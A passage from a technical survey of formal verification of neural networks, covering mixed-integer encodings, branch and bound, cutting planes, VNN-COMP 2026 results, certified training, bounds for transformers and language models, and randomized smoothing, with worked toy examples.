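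### One yes-or-no variable per neuron

The two cases of a ReLU can also go into the problem itself as a variable that must be 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) took this approach in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u and output r, the conditions are

**r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a = 0 or a = 1**

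If a = 1, the second and fourth conditions together force r = z. If a = 0, the first and third force r = 0. Everything is linear except the requirement that a be 0 or 1, so a general-purpose mixed-integer programming solver can find the exact lowest margin.

Such a solver usually begins by letting each a take any value from 0 to 1, which gives back the triangle relaxation. For a given z, the two upper limits on r are equal when a = (z − l)/(u − l), and r can then be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the triangle's upper line. On the toy network at ε = 0.4, the solver finds the lowest relaxed margin, −0.2, at the input (0.4, 0), where a₁ = a₂ = 0.75 and both neurons output 0.6. In the real network each a must be 0 or 1, so the solver has to try a₁ = 0 and a₁ = 1 separately.

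Any valid limits l and u lead to the same final answer, but loose ones make the search much longer. With limits of −8 and 8 on both z₁ and z₂, the relaxed margin would start at −7.4 instead of −0.2. α,β-CROWN uses this formulation for smaller networks and takes the limits from its own tuned bounds.

### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers now follow a general scheme called branch and bound, which König traces in this field to an algorithm by Bunel and colleagues. The verifier keeps a list of open cases and repeats a few steps:

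1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the whole region. If it is above zero, answer "verified". Otherwise the region is the first open case.
2. Take an open case and split it in two. The split can fix an unstable neuron as on or off, or divide the range of one input.
3. Compute a bound for each part, close the parts whose bound is above zero, and add the others to the list.
4. If an input with a margin of zero or less turns up, for example through an attack within one part, answer "falsified".
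5. If the list is empty, answer "verified". If the time is up, answer "undecided". Otherwise return to step 2.

For the toy network at ε = 0.4, splitting on neurons gives five bounds:

| Case | Margin in this case | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole square | 1 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) | −0.2 | split on z₁ |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 1 − ReLU(z₂) | 0.2 | closed |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 1 − z₁ − ReLU(z₂) | −0.2 | split on z₂ |
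| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | 1 − z₁ | 0.2 | closed |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | 1 − z₁ − z₂ | 0.2 | closed |

If z₁ ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs zero and the second outputs at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2. If z₁ ≥ 0, the bound does not improve. At the corner (0.4, 0.4), z₁ is 0.8 and z₂ is 0, but the triangle still allows the second neuron to output 0.4, which gives 1 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.2. Splitting this case on the sign of z₂ removes the remaining triangle and proves the claim in both parts. The three cases cover the square, so the claim is true.

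Splitting on neurons always ends, because each split removes one triangle and the network has finitely many neurons. Once a case has no unstable neurons left, its margin is linear and a linear program gives the exact minimum. NNV and nnenum can also get exact results geometrically, by pushing the region through the network layer by layer and cutting it wherever a neuron's input crosses zero. If the claim is false, this method can give the complete set of counterexamples. On the toy network at ε = 0.6, that set is a strip 0.1 wide along the right edge of the square, with two small triangles attached.

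### Splitting the inputs instead

Dividing the range of x₁ in half also works on the toy network. In the left half, where x₁ is at most 0, both neurons' inputs have an upper limit of 0.4 instead of 0.8, so the triangles shrink and the bound is 0.47. In the right half the bound is −0.07, so that half stays open. Halving its range of x₁ again gives bounds of 0.28 and 0.04, which completes the proof. Halving the range of x₂ instead would have given both parts a bound of exactly zero and left them open.

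The verifier can prove the property on the right half without another split. Its bound there, before it takes the minimum, is the linear function (1.4 − 4x₁)/3, which is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.35. Any counterexample in this half must therefore have x₁ ≥ 0.35, so the verifier can discard the rest. The neurons' limits are tighter in the remaining strip, and the new bound is 0.15. α,β-CROWN has used this kind of trimming, called Clip-and-Verify, since 2025 for both input and neuron splits. Its entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that trimming cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half in verifying the stability of neural controllers.

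Input splitting tightens the bounds on every neuron at once, and it works for nonlinear functions that have no on and off states. It suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, halving every range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. The verification tool PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

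The verifier is also not guaranteed to finish when the lowest margin is exactly zero. On the toy network at ε = 0.5, the claim is false because the margin is zero along the whole right edge. Boxes that touch this edge never get a bound above zero, however narrow they become, and the verifier finds a counterexample only if it tests an input exactly on the edge.

### Which neuron to split

The choice of which neuron to split first doesn't matter on the toy network. But on a network with thousands of unstable neurons, a poor choice can double the number of cases without improving any of the bounds. Splitting on z₁ had this problem in the case z₁ ≥ 0, where the bound didn't improve. The algorithm by Bunel and colleagues uses a rule called smart branching. Before each split, it computes quick, rough bounds for the parts that every possible split would produce, then chooses the split with the tightest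 bounds. Other tools estimate how strongly each neuron influences the output bound.

The number of splits a proof needs also depends on how the network is written. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is stable. Since z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), two unstable neurons can compute the same value. The ReluSplitter benchmark uses a tool that makes stable neurons unstable without changing the network's function. In 2026, α,β-CROWN decided all 120 of the benchmark's instances, with 96 proofs and 24 counterexamples. SuperSimple, which never splits, found the same 24 counterexamples but only 28 proofs. Rewriting a network does not change its counterexamples, but it can make a proof much harder to find.

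### Using the conditions that a split adds

Splitting on the sign of z lets us replace ReLU(z) by z in one case and by zero in the other. Each case also adds a condition, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, but CROWN does not use it in its final step, which finds the lowest value of a linear function over the whole region.

The one-input network with margin ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 0.3 and x between −1 and 0.5 shows why a verifier needs to enforce the condition that defines each case. When the first neuron is on and the second is off, x ≥ 0 and the margin is x + 0.3, with no relaxation left. A verifier that ignores the condition x ≥ 0 would minimize x + 0.3 over the whole interval and get −0.7 at x = −1, which is outside this case. It could not prove that the margin is positive in this case, even though it had split every neuron.

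β-CROWN brings the condition back with an adjustable number β that is zero or more. If z ≥ 0 holds in a case, then βz is never negative there, so subtracting it can only lower the margin:

**margin ≥ margin − βz if z ≥ 0, and margin ≥ margin + βz if z ≤ 0**

Each right-hand side is a valid lower bound in its case for every β ≥ 0. In the example, the bound becomes (1 − β)x + 0.3. Its minimum over x is −0.7 at β = 0 and rises at a rate of 1 as β increases. At β = 1 the term in x disappears and the bound is 0.3, the true minimum.

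When the backward pass reaches that neuron, the extra term changes the weight of z. The verifier then tunes the β values and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. With the best values, the result matches that of a linear program that includes the split conditions. The verifier needs no LP solver, and a graphics processor can handle many cases at once. König notes that bound propagation methods in general cannot use split conditions.

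The toy network at ε = 0.4 needed no β. The lowest point of each bound happened to lie inside its own case, so enforcing the condition would not have changed the minimum.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane carries information from one case to the others. Suppose the verifier first examines the case in which both toy neurons are on. The margin there is 1 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.2, so no counterexample has both neurons on. In terms of the yes-or-no variables, every counterexample satisfies

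**a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1**

The relaxed solution with a₁ = a₂ = 0.75 violates this cut. Each neuron's output is at most 0.8a, so the two outputs add up to at most 0.8 and the margin is at least 0.2, which proves the whole claim with one closed case and one cut.

The cut enters the bound the same way a split condition does. The verifier adds μ(a₁ + a₂ − 1) to the margin, with μ ≥ 0, and this term never raises the margin where the cut holds. Since the margin is at least 1 − 0.8a₁ − 0.8a₂, choosing μ = 0.8 cancels both variables and leaves a lower bound of 0.2. GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation to general cuts, and BICCOS infers cuts from the branch-and-bound search.

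In a larger network, closing a case may show that neurons 5 and 9 cannot both be on in any counterexample. The cut a₅ + a₉ ≤ 1 then tightens every open case in which neither neuron is fixed. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a related idea from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it records a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

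### What splitting added in VNN-COMP 2026

The competition allows a direct comparison between methods that stop after one round of bounds and methods that continue. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both build on the same library for computing bounds, auto_LiRPA. SuperSimple ran on a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, and α,β-CROWN on one of equal cost with a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

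| Benchmark | Tool | Proved | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (186 instances) | SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 94 |
| | α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (1,080) | SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 257 |
| | α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (200) | SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 167 |
| | α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 40 |

SuperSimple left 94 ACAS Xu instances undecided. The property held in 85 of them, and in the other nine its attack had missed a counterexample. Treating a failed attack as a sign that the property held would therefore have been wrong about one time in ten. PyRAT and Vibecheck arrived at the same counts as α,β-CROWN, which makes an error in the counts less likely.

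Splitting probably contributed little to the nine extra counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found every counterexample on ACAS Xu in about half a second or less, while most of its proofs took more than a second. This suggests that a better initial attack found the extra counterexamples, rather than a long search, although the results do not record which component found each one. The 85 additional proofs probably came from splitting, since SuperSimple had already tried the same kind of bounds on the whole region.

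On safeNLP, PGD found a counterexample in every box that had one, and all 257 boxes that SuperSimple left undecided had none, but only the proofs established this. Before the proofs, the share of boxes that the classifiers handle correctly throughout could have been anywhere from 15% to 39%. The proofs showed that it was 418 out of 1,080, or 39%, which was the upper limit from the attack.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, both tools found 33 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 properties but could not decide 40 within the limit of 100 seconds each. Between 63.5% and 83.5% of the properties therefore have no counterexample.

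SuperSimple's zero on this benchmark is partly because the developers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, and CROWN is one of SuperSimple's two bounding methods. The other, α-CROWN, might have proved some of the rest, but the networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and SuperSimple had no graphics processor to tune the bounds quickly. Some of α,β-CROWN's 127 proofs may also have come from tuned bounds alone, so the benchmark isolates the effect of splitting less clearly than ACAS Xu does.

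Some of the 40 undecided images may have counterexamples, since even the leading tools miss some that others find. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 38. On a benchmark of networks trained to be verifiable, each found 11, though not the same 11. Vibecheck took about four seconds to falsify one instance that α,β-CROWN left undecided, but it missed a counterexample that SuperSimple's plain PGD found in under three seconds.

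A gap in the other direction appears on SoundnessBench, where α,β-CROWN found 45 of the counterexamples that SuperSimple's PGD missed, and Vibecheck found 39. (α,β-CROWN also gave one answer there that the organisers counted as wrong.)

Across the whole regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,182. Of the 175 extra counterexamples, 95 come from six benchmarks on which SuperSimple has no recorded result, probably because it ran out of time or could not process the networks, so those 95 are not evidence that PGD is weak. The difference in proofs is much larger, with 544 for SuperSimple and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Some benchmarks hardly need splitting, though. On a malware classification benchmark, SuperSimple decided 149 of 150 instances, and α,β-CROWN added one proof.

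The competition lets developers adapt their tools to the benchmarks, so its results show what experts can achieve with them. König tested eight complete verifiers with their default settings, as an ordinary user would run them, on 79 image classifiers with 100 images each. On the CIFAR-10 networks with only ReLU nonlinearities, at an L∞ radius of 0.012, three verifiers that use graphics processors together decided 2,364 of 2,500 instances, but all three decided only 1,048 of the same instances. König concludes that the best tools complement each other more than any one dominates. If one complete verifier leaves an instance undecided, a different one may settle it.

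## What a proof costs as the network and the region grow

α,β-CROWN left 40 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties undecided after 100 seconds each. More time might settle some of them, but nobody can say in advance how much more, because the number of cases a verifier must examine can grow exponentially. The cost of an attack is fixed beforehand. PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts runs the network forwards and backwards at most 100,000 times, whatever the region. A larger network makes each pass slower, but the number of passes stays the same.

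### How the number of cases grows

The toy network shows the growth if we place several copies of it side by side. Each of the k copies has its own two inputs and its own two hidden neurons, and the margin depends on the average of their outputs:

**margin = 1 − (S₁ + … + Sₖ)/k, where each S is ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) for one copy**

The lowest margin is still 1 − 2ε, and the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of 1 − 3ε, however many copies there are. The claim is therefore true for ε between 1/3 and 0.5, but a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately has to split to prove it.

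Splitting both neurons of one copy takes three cases, as in the previous section. In each of them, the largest value that the relaxation allows for that copy falls from 3ε to 2ε. At ε = 0.4, that is a fall from 1.2 to 0.8. The average over all copies has to drop below 1, so in every case the verifier must split more than half of the copies. With ten copies it must split six, which makes 3⁶ = 729 cases. The same calculation for other radii gives these numbers of cases:

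| ε | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.34 | 3 | 729 |
| 0.36 | 27 | about 94 billion |
| 0.40 | 729 | about 2 × 10²⁴ |

At a million cases per second, a verifier would need about five times the age of the universe to finish the last entry. Yet in every row the claim is true and all 200 neurons of the larger network are unstable. The number of unstable neurons sets only an upper limit, here 2²⁰⁰ cases. The number of cases the verifier actually needs depends on how far its first bound falls short, which changes so quickly with the radius that a proof that is instant at 0.30 is infeasible at 0.40.

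The computation needed also depends on the method. A verifier that relaxes the two neurons of each copy together gets the exact bound at once, for any number of copies. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which suggests that no method has a shortcut like this for every network, but shortcuts may still exist for the networks people want to verify.

If the verifier splits the inputs instead of the neurons, the computation needed depends on how many input values can change. Input splitting therefore works for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but not for images in which every pixel can change.

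### Why the parameter count misleads

People often describe how far verification has come by the size of the largest verified network. The results that Ladner and colleagues report for VNN-COMP 2026 show why this says little:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that can change | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TLL (lattice networks) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
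| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the vision transformer instances undecided, although these networks have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16. Some of the difference in results arises because, for CIFAR-100 and the transformers, the developers removed images that a simple bound could already verify. The parameter counts also include zero weights, which are common in the TLL networks.

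VGG-16 classifies photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 colour values. The benchmark's regions range from a change to a single pixel to a change to every value. Each neuron in VGG-16's first layer takes input from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one pixel affects at most 576 of the layer's roughly 3.2 million neurons. The others keep a fixed value, so the verifier has nothing to relax there. The effect spreads in later layers, but the region still allows only a few input values to change.

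For the regions in which all the values can change, the computation needed for a proof depends on the radius, which Ladner and colleagues do not state in their description of the benchmark. The results suggest that it is very small, because classifiers with ordinary training usually have adversarial examples within a few brightness levels, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The time allowed was also generous, at 20 minutes per instance on average. The 18 proofs show that bounding methods can run on a network of this size, but not that VGG-16 resists changes as large as those attackers use. The same caution applies to other benchmarks with narrow regions, such as MetaRoom with its camera movements of 0.01 millimetres.

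ACAS Xu is a fairer measure of progress because its set of problems is fixed. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each decided all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Faster hardware explains part of this improvement, but nnenum decided 183 without a graphics processor (and gave one wrong answer).

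Size does not predict proof time even among these networks. All 45 have 300 neurons, but nnenum took 1.1 seconds for one proof and 77.5 seconds for another. PyRAT took 1.1 and 1.9 seconds on the same two instances. An instance that is hard for one tool can be easy for another, so a timeout depends on the tool as much as on the network.

### Training a network to be provable

The computation a proof needs depends heavily on how tight the bounds are, so one way to reduce it is to change the network. Certified training, which lowers an upper bound on the loss over the whole region, can reduce the computation by raising the true margin or by making the network easier to bound.

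With two classes and a margin m, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is low when the margin is high. The verified loss replaces m with its proven lower bound. On the original toy network at ε = 0.3, the lowest margin is 0.4 and the interval bound is −0.2, so the true worst-case loss is 0.51 and the verified loss is 0.80. The verified loss is higher because the interval bound is loose.

One might expect the tightest affordable bound to train the best networks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that the opposite is true in practice, "perhaps surprisingly": the best current methods use interval bounds, although these are relatively loose. The toy network suggests one reason. Suppose training can adjust the weight a on the second input, so that

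z₁ = x₁ + a·x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − a·x₂

The original network has a = 1. For every a between 0 and 1, the true lowest margin is 1 − 2ε, but the bounds depend on a:

- interval bound: 1 − 2(1 + a)ε
- triangle bound: 1 − (2 + a)ε

Lowering the weight a raises both bounds, and at a = 0 both are exact. The interval bound rises twice as fast, so training with it pushes a down harder. Its looseness on the original network does not matter in the end, because training changes the network until intervals describe it well. At ε = 0.3, the interval bound rises from −0.2 to 0.4, and a proof that needed triangles now takes one pass with intervals. Training has made the network easier to prove robust around (0, 0), but no more robust there.

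The example also shows why certified training reduces accuracy. With a = 0 the network ignores x₂. The original network gives the input (0.4, 0.8) the second label, because the second class scores 1.2 and the first scores 1. After training, the second class scores only 0.8, so the label changes. If the second label was correct, training has introduced an error.

A second possible reason is that tighter methods can make the loss jump. Suppose a neuron adds ReLU(z) to the margin, and z lies between −1 and u. CROWN bounds the neuron from below with the line 0 when u is less than 1 and with the line z once u reaches 1. A tiny change in u can therefore drop the neuron's lowest contribution to the bound from 0 to −1. Interval bounds give 0 in both cases, so they are tighter than CROWN's for this neuron once u reaches 1. Training relies on small changes in the weights causing small changes in the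 loss, so such jumps can interfere with it.

Interval bounds are also quick to compute, which matters because training recomputes them many times for every image. But the intervals are very wide in an untrained network, so training usually starts with the ordinary loss and gradually increases the radius from zero.

### Mixing proofs and attacks in the loss

Recent methods soften the interval loss because it overstates the danger so much that it costs a lot of accuracy. MTL-IBP (the second half stands for interval bound propagation) mixes it with the loss at an adversarial example:

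**loss = λ · (verified loss) + (1 − λ) · (adversarial loss)**

This is plain interval training when λ = 1 and adversarial training when λ = 0. On the original toy network at ε = 0.3, λ = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.66 if the attack finds the lowest margin. The true worst-case loss is at least the adversarial loss and at most the verified loss, so a mixture of the two can be closer to it than either one.

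SABR, another recent training method, uses PGD to find a point with high loss, then computes interval bounds for a smaller box around that point. Its loss covers only part of the region, so it is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. MTL-IBP's mixture is not an upper bound either. The guarantees come from a separate verifier, which has to prove each property for the finished network over the full region.

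Kaulen and colleagues found that some other settings matter about as much as the choice of method. Training at a somewhat larger radius than the one used for the final proofs often raises certified accuracy. A good schedule for moving from the ordinary loss to the verified loss often raises it too, though some earlier work had dropped this transition as unnecessary.

### What remains undecided after 1,000 seconds

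Certified training reduces the cost of a proof but doesn't remove it. Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP for a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The networks are CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network that researchers in this field commonly use, and a wider version of it. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy to give the range in which robust accuracy must lie:

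| Images and L∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
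| | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The upper ends are valid because every robust image was either proved robust or timed out. The timeouts should all be correctly labelled images, because a mislabelled image is its own counterexample and one pass through the network detects it. If some timeouts were mislabelled, the upper ends would be too high but still valid.

At 2/255, CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the two networks' ranges overlap. The wide network could be more robust but harder to verify. Certified accuracy alone therefore does not show which network is more robust, even though α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each image.

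The larger radius produced fewer timeouts, on 1% to 2% of the images instead of 7% to 14%. In the toy example a larger radius meant more work, but here the developers trained a different network for each radius, and the networks for 8/255 appear to be much easier to bound. For most images, α,β-CROWN either finished a proof or found a counterexample, so the low certified accuracy at 8/255 is due to the networks themselves and not a shortage of computing time. The robust accuracy of CNN-7 at 8/255 cannot exceed 36.83%, whichever verifier is used. The network also mislabels more than 40% of the unmodified test images.

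Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 properties (4.99%) timed out. α,β-CROWN spent 1,000 seconds on each of these, about 830 hours in total, without getting an answer.

The competition benchmark samples ten images per network, or 60 in total. In the first run, α,β-CROWN had taken less than 100 seconds on 24 of them and between 100 and 1,000 seconds on 18, and had timed out on the other 18. In the competition, which allowed about six minutes per instance on average, α,β-CROWN decided 38, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11. Vibecheck decided 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple, which does not split, proved none.

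### Comparing training methods

Each training method has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so one pair of figures per method does not show which method is better. A network with 80% standard and 62% certified accuracy is neither better nor worse than one with 78% and 64%, but it is better than one with 79% and 61% because both of its figures are higher. The networks that no other network beats on both figures form a Pareto front.

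Kaulen and colleagues computed such fronts for four methods: plain interval training, CROWN-IBP (which uses CROWN for the final bound), SABR and MTL-IBP. For each method and benchmark, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings. To save time, it estimated certified accuracy with fast incomplete methods and ran α,β-CROWN only on the most promising networks. In nearly all cases, the fronts were better than the results in earlier papers, including the papers that introduced the methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost six points of standard accuracy over the best earlier result. Some of the apparent progress since these older methods came from comparisons that ran them with poor settings.

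SABR and MTL-IBP do best at the smaller radii, SABR when standard accuracy matters more and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy does. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and the differences are small. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that methods have made only marginal gains at larger radii since the first interval-trained networks. Plain interval training is still one of the best choices there when standard accuracy matters more.

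Kaulen and colleagues also found that the usual figures are too high. Researchers in certified training commonly choose the settings that do best on the test set and then report accuracy on that same set, which favors settings that happen to suit those images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images and then tested on CIFAR-10, every front was worse than its counterpart from the usual procedure. Each proof remains valid for its image, but the share of certified images on the test set overstates what to expect on new images. Their main results still use the usual procedure, to keep them comparable with earlier work.

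Their experiments also show how long the last proofs take. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verifying the MTL-IBP networks took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. For SABR, the time fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. The fronts did not change, so a short limit is enough to compare training methods, and Kaulen and colleagues recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify instead of spending ever more time on the hard images. Measuring the robust accuracy of one particular network may still require the long limit, as the wide network above shows.

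### Transformers

Most of the networks discussed so far use ReLU, whose two linear pieces make exact answers possible. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to bound. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. In a step called attention, it computes a weight for every pair of positions and uses the weights to average the information from all positions. The weights and the information both depend on the input, so the network multiplies two uncertain values. It also passes the weights through softmax, which uses exponentials and a division.

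Products are harder than ReLUs because one split makes a ReLU linear in each case, while a product stays nonlinear however many times it is split. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the tightest convex relaxation of their product allows anything from 0 to 0.5 at the point x = y = 0.5, where the true value is 0.25. Halving both ranges gives four cases and reduces the largest error from 0.25 to 0.0625. Each further round of halving multiplies the number of cases by four and divides the error by four, so the error never reaches zero. α,β-CROWN handles products with GenBaB, a version of branch and bound that works for nonlinear functions in general.

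The error in bounding a product grows with the square of the width of its inputs' ranges, so a small radius greatly reduces the error in the first attention layer. Earlier layers widen the ranges that later layers receive, which limits the depth of the transformers a verifier can handle.

The transformers in VNN-COMP are therefore small. One has two layers and the other three, with three attention heads each. Their developers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to bound. The networks label 59.78% and 62.21% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Both were trained adversarially, one with a small share of interval loss added. The regions are L∞ balls of radius 1/255, so each colour value can change by at most one brightness level. The time limit was 100 seconds.

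α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. (ACT reported proofs for all 200, a result that needs separate checking.) These networks are far less accurate than ordinary image classifiers, and the changes are too small to see, but the tools still could not settle a large share of the images.

### Language models

Verifiers for language models mostly use the method that *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses for formal fairness certificates. The verifier represents the region as a zonotope, passes it through the network one layer at a time and checks that the result does not overlap with the unsafe outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this method to language models with CORA, which came sixth in VNN-COMP 2026. According to the same paper, verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks.

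*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a related method to two complete language models, BERT-tiny and GPT-2. BERT-tiny has 4.4 million parameters in two layers and classifies a sentence's sentiment as positive or negative. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters in 12 layers and predicts the next token. The method represents the possible outputs by a zonotope built from the Jacobian, a table of how quickly each output changes with each input value. It then widens the result by a safety multiplier to allow for error.

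For GPT-2, the claim is that the predicted token stays the same throughout the region. The model scores each of 50,257 tokens, and the Jacobian for all of these scores would take too much computation, so the method builds the zonotope for only a limited number of them.

At a radius of 0.002, the reported headline verification rate was 54% with a safety multiplier of 1.5. That multiplier let through some unsound verdicts, in which the method accepted false claims. Raising the multiplier to 2 removed them but lowered the rate to 40%. The researchers found no unsound verdicts at this setting in 450 tests, covering 150 text samples at three radii each.

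This is weaker evidence than a proof because the choice of multiplier rests on tests, and 450 tests without an error do not rule out an error on the next sentence. The GPT-2 part uses only 50 samples per radius. The figure of 124 million parameters therefore does not mean that anyone has proved properties of GPT-2 in the sense that Reluplex proved properties of ACAS Xu.

For text, the radius applies to the token embeddings, the numbers that represent the text inside the model. BERT-tiny uses 128 numbers per token and GPT-2 uses 768, so a ten-token sentence has 1,280 or 7,680 input values. Replacing a word replaces all the numbers for its tokens, and other words are unlikely to lie within 0.002 of the original. A verified region of this size therefore probably contains no other sentence. The proof shows that tiny changes to the embeddings do not change the output, but it does not show whether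 a paraphrase would.

In 2026 NeuralSAT's developers also proposed ZonoGPT, described in the paper's title as a step "towards" verifying large GPT models. The bounds in all of these methods still loosen with every attention layer, and the claims people care about, such as that no prompt makes a model reveal a password, cover far larger regions than any radius around one sentence.

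## Statistical guarantees for networks too large to verify

A network that is too large to bound can still be run thousands of times, and statistical methods turn those runs into guarantees. The guarantees hold with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, because the random sample may be unrepresentative.

### Counting violations in a random sample

The simplest method draws n random points from the region and checks each one. If a share v of the region violates the condition, all n points miss the violations with probability (1 − v)ⁿ, which is about 5% for v = 3/n. So if no violation appears, the violating share is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, meaning that a larger share would have produced a violation in the sample at least 95% of the time. At 99.9% confidence the limit is 6.9/n. These limits do not depend on the network's size or input dimension.

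This is the right kind of evidence when inputs really vary at random in a known way, as with sensor noise. It says little against an adversary. Take a linear classifier for small colour images, with 3,072 input values that can each change by up to ε, and suppose that

**margin = 0.5 − the average of all the changes, divided by ε**

At a random point the changes nearly cancel, so the margin is almost always between 0.46 and 0.54. The share of the region with a margin of zero or less is smaller than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. A billion random points would include no violation, and the resulting upper bound of 3 in a billion on that share would be correct. But a single gradient step that raises every value by ε reaches a margin of −0.5.

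SobolBox's "unsat" answers do not even come with a limit of this kind.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but its guarantee covers every input in an L2 ball, including those an adversary would choose. It replaces the original classifier, called the base classifier, with a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the base classifier most often gives to copies of an input x with random noise added.

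Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the technique as a provable defence, and Li and colleagues improved the guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that the vote alone can justify. Their procedure for one image has four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of x, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and classify the copies. The most frequent class, A, is the candidate.
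2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get class A.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit pA on the true probability of class A. The limit may be too high with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. If pA is above one half, certify class A within the L2 radius **σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)**. Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the mean, that has a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about 2 for 0.977.

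The proof that this radius is valid treats the noisy copies as a round cloud of points centred on x. Changing x by δ moves the cloud by δ without changing its shape. Class A holds at least a share pA of the original cloud, and we need to show that it holds more than half of the moved one. We know nothing else about the base classifier, so we must assume that class A's region is the one whose share falls the most when the cloud moves. The move raises the density of points in front and lowers it behind, and the ratio of new to old density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. In the worst case, therefore, a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates class A behind it from the other classes in front.

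A share pA of the original cloud lies on x's side of the boundary, so the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) away from x. If δ is shorter than this, the centre of the moved cloud is still on that side, and so is more than half of the cloud. If δ is longer, this worst-case classifier changes its vote, so no larger radius is valid for every base classifier with the same pA.

### A worked example

Suppose σ = 0.5, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and all 100,000 noisy copies get the same class. If the true probability of that class were p, this would happen with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.001 gives a lower limit on p of 0.001^(1/100000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that limit is 3.81, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9.

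The radius falls quickly when the vote is less clear. The last column below gives the largest L∞ box that fits inside the ball for a photograph of 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values, measured in brightness levels of 1/255:

| Copies that agree | pA at least | L2 radius | Half-width of the L∞ box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.1 | 0.08/255 |
| 80,000 | 0.796 | 0.4 | 0.27/255 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.1 | 0.75/255 |
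| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.9 | 1.25/255 |

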